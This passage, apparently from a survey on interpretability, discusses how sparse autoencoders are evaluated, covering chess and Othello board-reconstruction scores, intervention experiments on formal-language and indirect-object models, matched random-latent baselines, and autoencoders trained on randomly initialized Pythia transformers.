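Karvonen and colleagues point out that the random network can score highly on properties related to the move number or to simple patterns in the text. Most players still have a queen early in the game, so a latent that fires on early moves detects the queen well. Castling appears in the text as "0-0", which is one such simple pattern. Training barely changed coverage for "player can give check". If that property holds in 35% of positions, a latent that always fires would score 0.52.

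The en passant result is stronger evidence of a board representation than the perfect score for check. En passant, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after certain pawn moves, is rare, and the random network's latents almost entirely fail to detect it. The random network also fails on check, but chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so a trained network could learn to detect that character without computing the board position.

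### Pieces on their starting squares

Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares from both scores. To explain why, they give the example of an autoencoder trained on the first layer of the chess model, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its board reconstruction score was 0.52 with these pieces included and 0.01 without them.

Early in a game, most pieces have not moved, so a latent that indicates only that it is the third move is a precise detector for many of them. The score of 0.52 came from a token's position in the text. The exclusion lowered the F1 of the linear probe on the sixth layer only from 0.99 to 0.98.

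Probes on random-weight networks probably benefited from the same shortcut. In Karvonen's first chess paper, which counted starting squares, their F1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 depending on the piece. In the later paper, which excluded starting squares, a probe on a random network scored 0.26 for piece positions. A drop is what we would expect, though the two measurements may differ in other ways.

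The first layer is a useful control because it has been trained on chess text but has not yet computed much of the position. A score that is already high there must come from something simpler. In the blog post, Karvonen adds that the amount of board information rose and fell across layers in the same way for probes, autoencoders and individual neurons. The neurons did surprisingly well at reconstructing the board, though the autoencoders did better.

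### Differences that the standard scores missed

The new scores, coverage and reconstruction, were broadly consistent with L0 and loss recovered. Both were highest for autoencoders that had a high loss recovered with few active latents, at the point where activating more latents no longer raised loss recovered much. But the new scores also differed between autoencoders with the same L0 and loss recovered.

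Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues had expected this because a larger dictionary has more capacity. However, part of the advantage in coverage may arise simply because adding latents can't lower coverage, just as it can't lower the mean max cosine similarity. Board reconstruction is partly protected from this effect, because a latent that seemed precise by luck on the first 1,000 games would make mistakes on the second 1,000.

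The other difference involved a new training method called p-annealing. The usual penalty adds up the latents' values, so one latent with a value of 4 is penalized as much as four latents with a value of 1. P-annealing instead adds up zᵖ, where z is a latent's value, and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty is 4^0.2, or about 1.3, for the single latent and still 4 for the four latents. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active latents, and large values are penalized less. Starting at p = 0.2 would make training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

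Karvonen and colleagues compared p-annealing with gated autoencoders, which determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. Gated autoencoders need 50% more computation each time they run. The two methods looked very similar on the standard scores, although the gated autoencoders had a higher loss recovered in chess. P-annealing typically did best on the board scores.

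This comparison shows that the board scores contain information that L0 and loss recovered lack. Whether the higher-scoring autoencoder is better depends on whether the chosen properties are the right target. If the network represents combinations of pieces, an autoencoder with higher coverage might be splitting those combinations into individual squares because doing so lowers its penalty.

### Earlier and later experiments

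Robert Huben and colleagues had earlier reported a more pessimistic result for Othello. They trained their own version of Othello-GPT and an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on its sixth layer. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the player's disc or hold the opponent's disc, which gives 192 square states. Linear probes could detect 180 of these accurately. Only nine states had a latent that detected them with an AUC above 0.9, and all nine were for empty squares. After Huben changed the layer and stopped using the same weights for the encoder and decoder, the number rose to 33.

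The gap between 33 of 180 and a reconstruction score of 0.95 comes partly from the different criteria. Huben and colleagues looked for single latents that could separate positions with a given square state from all others. Board reconstruction also accepts latents that detect only some of those positions, provided they are rarely wrong when they fire. For example, one of Huben's latents fired most strongly when white discs filled all the squares from F2 to F6, which makes it a precise detector for those five squares even though it is a poor detector for any one of them. The experiments also differed in other ways. Huben's network made illegal moves 5% of the time, hundreds of times as often as the original, and his dictionary was a quarter the size of the smallest one Karvonen and colleagues used.

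*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) later used coverage to compare language models trained on chess, treating each neuron in a hidden layer as a latent. A model with a very wide hidden layer had a coverage of 0.53, while a narrower model with a similar total number of parameters had 0.45 using an autoencoder. Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that wide, sparsely active networks are easier to interpret. But the wide layer had 8,192 neurons and the autoencoder had 4,096 latents, so coverage was calculated from twice as many candidates for the wide layer. Given the effect of dictionary size in the earlier experiments, this may account for some of the difference.

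Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether autoencoders help to detect rule violations rather than board positions. They inserted illegal moves into Othello games and measured how far Othello-GPT's activations moved from one turn to the next. A detector based on these distances, which used no labels, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. They then measured the same turn-to-turn distances in the latents of eight types of autoencoder. Several types did better than the raw activations, with gated autoencoders best at about 75%, but others did not. This is a different sort of known-answer test because an autoencoder passes only if a known event is easier to detect from its latents than from the raw activations.

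### Does the network use these properties?

The main objection to coverage and board reconstruction is that researchers chose which properties to measure. The network may represent a position with different variables, so an autoencoder that captured those variables perfectly might score well below 1. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Karvonen writes in the blog post that nobody knows what the maximum coverage should be.

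Coverage can be misleading when the labels differ from the features a model uses, as the history of Othello-GPT shows. Li and colleagues first looked for black and white discs, which any human player would consider the natural description. If someone had computed coverage with those labels on both players' turns, an autoencoder with perfect latents for "mine" and "yours" would have scored badly, because its latent for "my disc on C4" would have matched the label "black disc on C4" only on Black's turns.

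The linear probes partly address this concern by showing that the information about each square is present in a linear form, and the editing experiments show that the network uses it to choose moves. The evidence for board positions in both games is therefore stronger than a successful probe alone, which Shi and colleagues rank near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature.

Probes also help to interpret low autoencoder scores on individual properties. The linear probe on the chess model had an F1 of only 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the model probably doesn't represent such properties linearly, which would explain why an autoencoder misses them. For "player can give check", by contrast, the probe reached 0.93 while the best autoencoder had a coverage of 0.54, so the autoencoder missed information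 that a direction in the activations could have provided.

An accurate linear probe does not show that the network represents each square separately. Suppose the network had one direction for each common combination of pieces, and ten of these combinations included a knight on f3. A linear probe could detect the knight almost perfectly by adding up the ten directions, and an edit along their sum might still change the network's moves. The side effects of deleting a pawn in the chess model are a reason to take this possibility seriously, although overlapping directions for separate squares could also explain them.

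A network that can decode the board in one setting also may not rely on it in every setting. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Vafa and others in which the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that led to the same board. The autoencoder experiments used the version trained on random games, which did not have this problem. The chess model, however, learned from games between people, so it might.

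Networks may also use variables that nobody put on the list. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT linearly represents which discs the last move flipped. The chess model represents the players' skill, and when Karvonen strengthened that representation, the eight-layer model's win rate in games that began with 20 random moves rose from 15.7% to 31.3%. Finding a latent for skill would be a discovery, but it would not raise either score. Latents that track only superficial features of the text don't lower the scores either, and Karvonen and colleagues found many of them.

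The objection therefore weakens the evidence from low scores more than from high ones. When reconstruction rises from 0.01 on a random network to 0.85 on a trained one, the latents must carry information about the board that the network acquired through training, whatever other variables it uses. With a coverage of 0.48, the autoencoder may have failed to separate the network's features, or it may have found features that themselves combine several properties of the board. Editing individual latents could help distinguish these explanations. If the network has a single feature for "pawn on e4 and knight on f3", switching off the corresponding latent should stop both pieces in those positions from affecting the network's output, without changing the knight's effect elsewhere.

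## Other trained networks whose variables are known

In the chess and Othello experiments, researchers changed the networks' moves by editing activations along directions found by probes. Coverage and board reconstruction were measured without such edits, so a latent that matched "white knight on f3" perfectly might have had no effect on the moves. In a few other networks with known variables, researchers have edited the latents themselves and measured the effect on the output.

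### Correlation and effect

Suppose a latent has the value z on some input, and an experimenter sets it to z′. If the latent's decoder direction is d, the activation vector changes by (z′ − z)d. For a small change, an output y of the network, such as the log-probability of a word, then changes by about

(z′ − z) × (d · ∇y)

Here ∇y is the gradient, which gives how fast y changes in each direction of activation space. A latent's correlation with a variable depends only on the inputs where z is high. Its effect on y also depends on d · ∇y, which is close to zero if later layers don't use the direction d. Reducing a latent from 8 to 0 changes y by only 0.08 if d · ∇y is 0.01, whereas reducing one from 2 to 0 changes y by 1 if d · ∇y is 0.5.

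In a language model example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a method that ranks latents by their statistical association with a behaviour selected 39 for one task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish", but zeroing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Zeroing the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as zeroing the 23rd, so its small effect was not due to a small edit.

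### Formal languages

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on strings from three artificial grammars. Fixed rules generate every string, so a program can compute the variables needed to continue it:

- Dyck-2 consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. Its main variable is depth, the number of brackets still open.
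- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three arguments. Its main variable is a counter of how many more expressions the string needs.
- English is a grammar for simple sentences, with ten words for each of six parts of speech. Its main variable is the part of speech.

The Expr counter starts at 1, and a symbol with n arguments adds n − 1 to it. In "+ × 2 3 4", the two operators raise the counter to 3 and the three digits reduce it to 0, which completes the expression. After "+ × 2 3", exactly one more expression is needed.

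Each transformer had two layers and activation vectors with 128 entries, and more than 99% of the strings it generated were valid. Menon and colleagues trained autoencoders on the first layer's output, looked through the latents by hand and proposed explanations. They then computed the correlation between each latent's activity and its explanation:

| Variable | Grammar | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
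| Exactly one more expression needed | Expr | 0.972 |
| Adjective | English | 0.985 |
| Verb | English | 0.964 |
| Adverb | English | 0.999 |
| Conjunction | English | 0.932 |
| Depth of 11 or more | Dyck-2 | 0.924 |

The counter result is the most impressive because the counter depends on the whole sequence, whereas a latent can track adjectives by responding to ten particular words.

These latents appeared only under some training choices. To measure the quality of an autoencoder, Menon and colleagues replaced the first layer's output with the reconstruction and counted how many of the generated strings were still valid. The percentages below are averages over several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels:

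| Autoencoder and normalization | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, none | 49.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 |
| TopK, inputs | 50.0 | 99.8 | 80.8 |
| TopK, inputs and decoder directions, with an extra bias | 3.5 | 69.1 | 50.1 |
| TopK, inputs and reconstructions | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| ReLU with a penalty, none | 0.0 | 33.3 | 0.3 |

Because these are averages, a well-tuned autoencoder could do better than the average in its row. But whether the model still worked could depend on a choice as minor as what to normalize. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) used the same English grammar and found that the match between latents and parts of speech also depended on the architecture. The SpaDE architecture had latents with a perfect F1 score, while ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored lower and needed a different sparsity level for each part of speech.

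### Changing the latents

Menon and colleagues then fixed one latent at a chosen value while the model generated text. They used values from minus the latent's maximum to its maximum, in case the latent represented the variable with the opposite sign.

For the counter, they listed four unfinished expressions that needed 1, 2, 4 and 8 more expressions. If the model relied on the latent for "exactly one more", setting it high should have made the model stop after one. Instead, the model produced exactly the required number every time, whether the latent was set to its negative maximum, zero or its positive maximum. Fixing the adjective latent did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences, and the latents for other parts of speech gave similar results.

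The model must still have used the counter or some equivalent, because it could not otherwise have completed the expressions correctly. The second layer received only the reconstruction, so the information it needed must have come through other latents. Several latents might have carried the counter, or the second layer might have computed it from latents that identified the individual symbols. Changing groups of latents together would help distinguish these explanations. Duplication of the counter across latents is especially plausible for the English model. Its autoencoder could use 128 latents at once, as many as the activation vector has dimensions, whereas the autoencoder with the counter latent used at most 16.

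### Training latents to have effects

As a possible remedy, Menon and colleagues added a term to the autoencoder's loss. Let g be the function that computes the model's output scores from the latents, and let l₁ and l₂ be the latent values for two tokens in the same string. The new term is the squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. It is small if moving the latents part of the way from one token to the other moves the output the same part of the way. For each token, the method picks the l₂ closest to l₁, so that even small changes to the latents have to matter.

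With this term, the autoencoder learned latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that had the expected effects. Raising the adjective latents made nouns more common, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, and raising the verb latents made verbs rarer. These results make the earlier null results more credible by confirming that the intervention can reveal an effect. However, the sentences quickly became ungrammatical once the mix of words shifted substantially.

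The new term also changed which variables the autoencoder found. The autoencoder had no interpretable latents for Dyck-2 or Expr, and none for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions in English. Menon and colleagues' explanation is that the term rewards a linear g, whereas attention is highly nonlinear. The words that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb are the same wherever it appears, so the model can predict them without attention. The words that can follow a noun depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The method therefore tends to find variables with simple effects and can miss others that the model needs.

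### The indirect-object task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task that GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, can perform. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and others had already traced how it does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and later heads use this information to copy the other name to the output.

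Makelov and colleagues described each sentence with three variables: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They built a dictionary of features from the values of these variables. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation vector over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding one feature for each variable to the overall average gives a reconstruction that uses only three features.

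To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted the feature for Mary and added the one for Anna. They then compared the model's prediction with the one it made when they inserted the real activations from a sentence about Anna. For the indirect object and the order of the names, the two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. The test was less informative for the repeated name, because the predictions mostly agreed even without an edit.

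The labelled dictionary served as a benchmark for autoencoders, which learn without labels. For each sentence, an algorithm chose a limited number of latents to remove or add to bring the activation vector as close as possible to that of the other sentence. No one therefore had to interpret the latents before the test.

Editing two to six latents in autoencoders trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names, but edits could change the indirect object only slightly. In autoencoders trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often required editing 32 or more latents. Such edits sometimes removed almost everything in the reconstruction, and replacing a whole activation vector works with any dictionary. The labelled dictionary is not a strict upper limit, though, because it gives each feature a fixed strength and contains only the variables the researchers chose.

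Here, a latent's correlation with a variable partly predicted its effect. Makelov and colleagues matched each latent to the description with the highest F1, allowing combinations such as a group of names in a particular position. In the autoencoders trained on the task, keeping only latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance. Edits restricted to the best-matching latents for a variable worked nearly as well as edits that could use any latents. These results are more encouraging than the grammar results, perhaps because the experimenters changed several latents together, at places in the network that Wang and others had already shown to matter for the task.

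### Variables that an autoencoder misses

The autoencoders in this experiment also mostly missed a variable that the network used. In one attention head, removing the indirect object affected the model's choice about as much as removing the repeated name. The autoencoders learned latents for many individual indirect objects but for few repeated names, even after Makelov and colleagues tried a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties.

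The feature vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, so they contributed more to the reconstruction. When Makelov and colleagues shrank these features, the autoencoders learned more latents for repeated names. This is evidence that the autoencoders favoured the variable with the larger activations, although the network used both.

Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case from work by Braun and others. The direction with the highest variance at one site in a network had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder still used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two.

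### Later work on larger models

Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly and expected that better training could improve the results. Researchers have since moved to larger models and more varied tasks. RAVEL, which SAEBench applies to Gemma-2-2B, also compares edits with a known target, but it uses one set of latents for all examples of an attribute instead of choosing a new set for each sentence.

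Supervised methods continued to outperform sparse autoencoders in several later comparisons. Shi and colleagues report that Wu and others (2025) tested autoencoders on steering a model and detecting concepts, against methods including probes and directions computed from differences between averages, which are much like the labelled features for Mary and Anna. The autoencoders were not competitive. This is mainly evidence about their usefulness, but it suggests that the gap on the indirect-object task was not specific to GPT-2 Small.

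### Comparison with matched random latents

Almost any change to an activation vector moves the output a little, so an experimenter also needs to know how large an effect to expect from an arbitrary latent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* addresses this in the small network that forecasts implied volatility. The network was trained on detailed price data from 45 trading sessions for options on SPY, a large US stock fund. The experimenters know the variables because they can compute them from the market data.

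A standard analysis found five groups of latents that recurred across training runs with different random seeds. A linear model could also estimate several of the variables from the latents, with an R² between 0.27 and 0.49 on new data. (An R² of 1 would mean perfect estimates.) The experimenters then altered each latent and compared the change in the forecast with the effect of altering other latents from the same autoencoder:

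| Concept | Estimated from the latents | Effect on the forecast above the random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between strike price and fund price | Not reported | Yes, 4.49 times the baseline |
| Past skew | Yes | No |
| Past curvature | Yes | No |
| Fund price | Yes | No |
| Interest rates | Not reported | No |

Only one of the five apparently stable concepts survived, and its effect would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The joint effect of past skew and the strike-price gap is less certain. It was larger than the effect of most of 300 random pairs of latents (p = 0.030), but five concepts form ten pairs. If the experimenters tested all ten, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 26% of the time, assuming independent tests.

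The choice of random latents matters too, because a latent that fires often will usually have a larger total effect than a rare one, whatever it represents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) therefore compares each latent with others that fire about as often. It also excludes latents so active that removing them damages the reconstruction in general. The paper counts a latent as causal for a concept only if its effect is large enough, exceeds that of the matched latents and is specific to the concept.

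The last condition requires more than the volatility experiment tested. A large change in the forecast shows that the network is sensitive to a latent, but not that the latent plays the role of the strike-price gap. To test that, an experimenter could change the strike price in the input and check whether altering the latent changes the forecast in the same way. In the indirect-object experiment, the sentence about Anna provided this kind of comparison because it determined what a successful edit should achieve.

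### A matching direction that never fires

As with absorption, a latent can have the right decoder direction and still not respond to its feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested this in the toy network with 22 well-represented features by switching off the latent that best matched each one. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 latents never fired when their feature was present, so switching them off had no effect. In a degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 never fired for their feature, including some whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with it.

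Some of these cases arose because the network stored pairs of features in opposite directions. The matching rule ignored the sign, so one latent could be the closest match for both features in a pair, but it fired for only one of them. Switching it off did nothing when the other feature was present, but the experimenter could still control that feature by adding or subtracting the latent's decoder direction. A latent can therefore fail a test that removes it and pass a test that adds its direction.

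A check on an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small found one inactive latent among seven that matched a concept. The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

### Which standard scores can detect the difference

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing use only the latents' values, so they cannot show whether a latent affects the output. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests correlation more carefully, by comparing pairs of inputs that differ in one labelled attribute and checking whether the matching latents change in the right direction. This can expose a latent that responds to something that often accompanies the attribute, rather than to the attribute itself, but it still does not test whether the network uses the latent.

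Loss recovered measures the network's output, but with the whole activation vector replaced at once. In the Expr experiments, models with TopK reconstructions produced almost entirely valid strings, although changing the counter latent had no effect. Two of the SAEBench tests that delete latents, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, measure the effect on a probe's accuracy rather than on the model's output. Both tests also use the same probes to select which latents to delete.

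RAVEL measures how edits change the model's output, but the edits usually change several latents at once. An experimenter could test a single latent by limiting RAVEL's mask to it and comparing its score with those of other latents that fire equally often.

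## Autoencoders trained on randomly initialized transformers

Researchers can apply the null-model test to a general-purpose language model by replacing its weights with random numbers and training an autoencoder on the resulting activations.

### Shuffled weights in a one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this test in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They had trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. To test whether its latents reflected the model or only correlations in the text, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained a second autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

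Many latents from the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find explanations that made much sense. In the trained model, many latents depended on context. One fired on base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits, and seemed to fire more on strings that encoded readable text. The researchers concluded that training had created richer structure than that in the distribution of tokens alone.

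They reached this conclusion by examining the latents. The automated scores distinguished the two models less clearly, because the correlations between predicted and actual activity were similar for both.

### Five versions of each Pythia model

Heap and colleagues ran the test on a much larger scale. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

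- The trained version has its original weights.
- The fully re-randomized version has Gaussian random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This includes the embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector.
- The partly re-randomized version keeps the trained embeddings, and the trained matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. All other weights are random.
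- The step-0 version has the weights that the developers saved before training began.
- The noise control has trained weights, but every occurrence of a token starts from a new random vector, so no word has a stable representation.

Training changes the size of the weights, so matching the variance guards against differences in score that come only from that size. The re-randomized versions resembled the trained one more closely than step 0 did, especially in the sum of the latents' values in larger models.

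Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on residual stream activations from 100 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder used k = 32 and had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest transformer and 262,144 for the largest. They drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation of each one. They scored the explanations by fuzzing, in which the same model uses the explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

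### Scores for trained and random networks

The trained and random versions scored much closer to each other than to the noise control, which performed near chance. Detection, in which the judge assesses whole passages without highlights, showed a similar pattern at all five sizes.

For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues also list the scores of two randomly chosen latents at each of eight layers. These are the averages of the listed scores, with eight latents in each cell:

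| Version | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Partly re-randomized | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The trained network has the highest average score in the earlier layers, but all three random networks score higher in the later ones. The samples are small, and scores for single latents vary so much that each average could easily be off by 0.04. But the curves based on 100 latents also show the trained network's scores falling in later layers. A researcher who chose a layer by its auto-interpretability score would therefore tend to choose an early one.

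In the three smallest models, scores generally fell with depth, whereas Pythia-1B showed no overall decline. Scores also rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as the autoencoder grows. This is plausible because Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the smallest autoencoder has fewer latents than there are tokens, while the largest has about five per token. An autoencoder on a small random network may have to combine several tokens in one latent, which makes the latent harder to explain.

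The main result held with ten times as much training data for two of the models, with between 16 and 128 latents per dimension, and with k = 16. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also trained a restricted autoencoder with only two latents per dimension and k = 4. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar to those of the others. So the score can also fail to identify an autoencoder that reconstructs badly. However, the scores of an autoencoder trained on only a million tokens did drop sharply in the later layers.

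*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating such comparisons as a hypothesis test, in which the experimenter calculates the same score for many random networks and counts how often they do as well as the trained one. If training made no difference, a trained network would still score higher than all three random ones a quarter of the time, so its lead in the early layers of this sample is weak evidence. In the later layers, adding more random networks is unlikely to make the trained network's score look exceptional.

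### From autoencoders to metrics

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. That version suggested that autoencoders give limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, has a title about automated interpretability metrics instead. Its abstract adds the qualifier "in many settings" to the claim that the scores are similar, and Heap and colleagues now describe the standard metrics as useful but insufficient.

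The experiment supports this narrower claim better because it compared scores, and two autoencoders can get equal scores without finding the same kinds of latents.

### High scores for wrong explanations

Some of the explanations listed for Pythia-6.9B latents also did not match the text the latents fired on, yet received high fuzzing scores. One latent from the fully re-randomized network fired on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Llama explained it as polite expressions of gratitude, and the explanation scored 0.946. A latent from the step-0 network fired on "Sant", as in "Santorini", but its explanation was about past-tense verbs and scored 0.923. Another fired on "thel", mostly in the name "Ethel", and scored 0.937 with an explanation about places where people gather.

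The judge may have relied on the same letters recurring in the highlights, regardless of the explanation. Or the explanations may describe other passages in which the latents also fired. Heap and colleagues do not discuss these cases. If the judge did rely on repeated letters, fuzzing would favour random networks, because their latents are the most likely to fire on the same few letters every time.

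Some latents in the trained network had the opposite problem. One in layer 28 fired on part of the name "Procter", and all five passages listed for it were about Procter & Gamble. Llama described it as firing on fragments of words, and that description scored only 0.713. A latent in layer 16 fired on street numbers in Austrian, Swiss, Italian and German addresses. Its explanation mentioned only numbers used as identifiers or reference values, but scored 0.957. Fuzzing hardly penalized the missing context, because the judge only had to recognize highlighted numbers.

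There is broader evidence that the scoring method matters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (ICML 2026), tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score on Pythia-160M and another language model. It varied four aspects of the scoring method and found that the scores did not reflect stable properties of the latents. According to a reply in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen and other researchers who responded online to Heap and colleagues considered the result valid but thought that the scoring method partly explained it.

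This criticism limits what the experiment can show about autoencoders but supports the conclusion about metrics. Heap and colleagues scored their autoencoders with an open-source version of a common method, so other researchers' scores may have the same weakness.

### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Explained variance was also similar for the trained and random versions. It was often far lower for the noise control. The control's reconstruction errors also tended to grow from layer to layer, while those of the other versions shrank. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because Gaussian noise has the least structure of any distribution with a given mean and variance, so an autoencoder has little to exploit. Explained variance can therefore indicate that the input has structure, but not that the network has learned anything.

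Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison. It measures how far the reconstruction restores the network's ability to predict the next token, and a random network has no such ability. A network that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8. A random network has a loss about that high whether it runs on its original activations, reconstructions or zeros.

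Suppose its loss is 11.0 with the original activations and 10.9 with zeros. If the reconstruction gives a loss of 10.95, the score is

(10.95 − 10.9) / (11.0 − 10.9) = 0.5

If the reconstruction gives a loss of 10.85 instead, the score is −0.5, so a meaningless difference of 0.1 in the loss has changed the score by a whole point. In a trained network, where replacing the activations with zeros might raise the loss by 8, the same difference would change the score by only about 0.01. A low or erratic loss-recovered score for a random network is therefore not evidence that the score detects learned features.

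### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' latents were simpler than the trained network's, and they used token entropy to check. For each latent, they took the passages on which it was most active and calculated the share pₜ of its total activity that fell on each token t. The entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activity equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4. The values that Heap and colleagues list seem to be on a reduced scale, because even latents that fire on many different words have values below 1. These are the averages for the same latents as before:

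| Version | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Partly re-randomized | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Only the trained network's latents spread over more tokens in later layers. The later layers of the random networks have latents for "record", "vegetables" and the ampersand, each with an entropy of almost exactly 0. The ampersand latent has a perfect fuzzing score of 1.000. Nine of the 16 latents listed for the trained network have an entropy above 0.4, but none of the 48 listed for the random networks exceeds 0.37.

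Entropy and fuzzing score together are more informative than entropy alone. In the random networks, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse explanations. The two with the highest entropies in the sample, 0.35 and 0.37, scored only 0.62 and 0.66. This relationship was weaker in the trained network, where some latents, such as the one for street numbers, had both a high entropy and a high score. Another, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90, responded to surnames, and the passages listed for it were mostly about film stars.

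In this sample, three of the 16 trained latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.85, compared with none of the 48 random ones. These cut-offs were chosen after looking at the data, so they would need testing on new latents. But a researcher could combine the two measures in this way, since each fails alone.

Token entropy can also make a complex latent look simple. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one autoencoder that responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts. A latent that fired on "the" only in texts about machine learning would have an entropy of 0, the same as one that fired on every "the". Token entropy also ignores how words are related, so four synonyms give the same entropy as four unrelated words, and different capitalizations of one word can count as different tokens.

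A more direct measure would be the share of a latent's variance that the current token can predict:

Var(E[z | token]) / Var(z)

Here z is the latent's value. The ratio is 1 if the latent always has the same value on the same token. Suppose instead that a latent is 1 on "the" in machine learning texts and 0 everywhere else, and that 1% of occurrences of "the" are in such texts. Knowing that the token is "the" then barely helps predict whether the latent is active, and the ratio is about 0.01. The ratio would therefore distinguish the two kinds of latent for "the" that have the same token entropy.

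### Why random networks have interpretable latents

The simplest explanation is that the text itself is sparse. Before the first layer, the activation vector for a token is that token's embedding. If we treat each token as a feature, exactly one of about 50,000 features is active at a time, which is as sparse as data can be. By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, identifying the active feature takes about ln(50,000), or 11, dimensions, and even the smallest Pythia model has 512. The autoencoder's problem is therefore easy, even if the embeddings are random.

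This structure can persist in later layers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A token's embedding stays a significant part of the sum unless the layers' outputs become much larger than it. This would explain why latents for single words appear even in the last layers of a random network.

Two comparisons in the experiment support this account. The noise control, which has trained weights and is run on ordinary text but has no stable vector for each token, scores at chance. The fully re-randomized network scores high with no trained weights, and it does have a stable vector for each token. It also scores about as well as the partly re-randomized network, although only the latter's embeddings contain information about what words mean. This suggests that high scores depend more on each token having a consistent vector than on that vector being meaningful.

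A random layer may also preserve sparse structure in its own output, since multiplying by a matrix changes the feature directions but not their sparse strengths. Heap and colleagues' version of this derivation also includes Gaussian noise, which remains Gaussian after the multiplication. An autoencoder could still recover the same features if the new directions remain distinct, which they usually do with random weights. If the matrix has n rows of independent Gaussian entries, the cosine similarity of two directions typically changes by no more than about 1/√n. This is 0.044 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.016 for the largest.

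A third possibility is that random layers make activations sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data with the Conjecture team's method and settings. They passed the data through a small random network with one hidden layer and trained autoencoders on its inputs and outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation.

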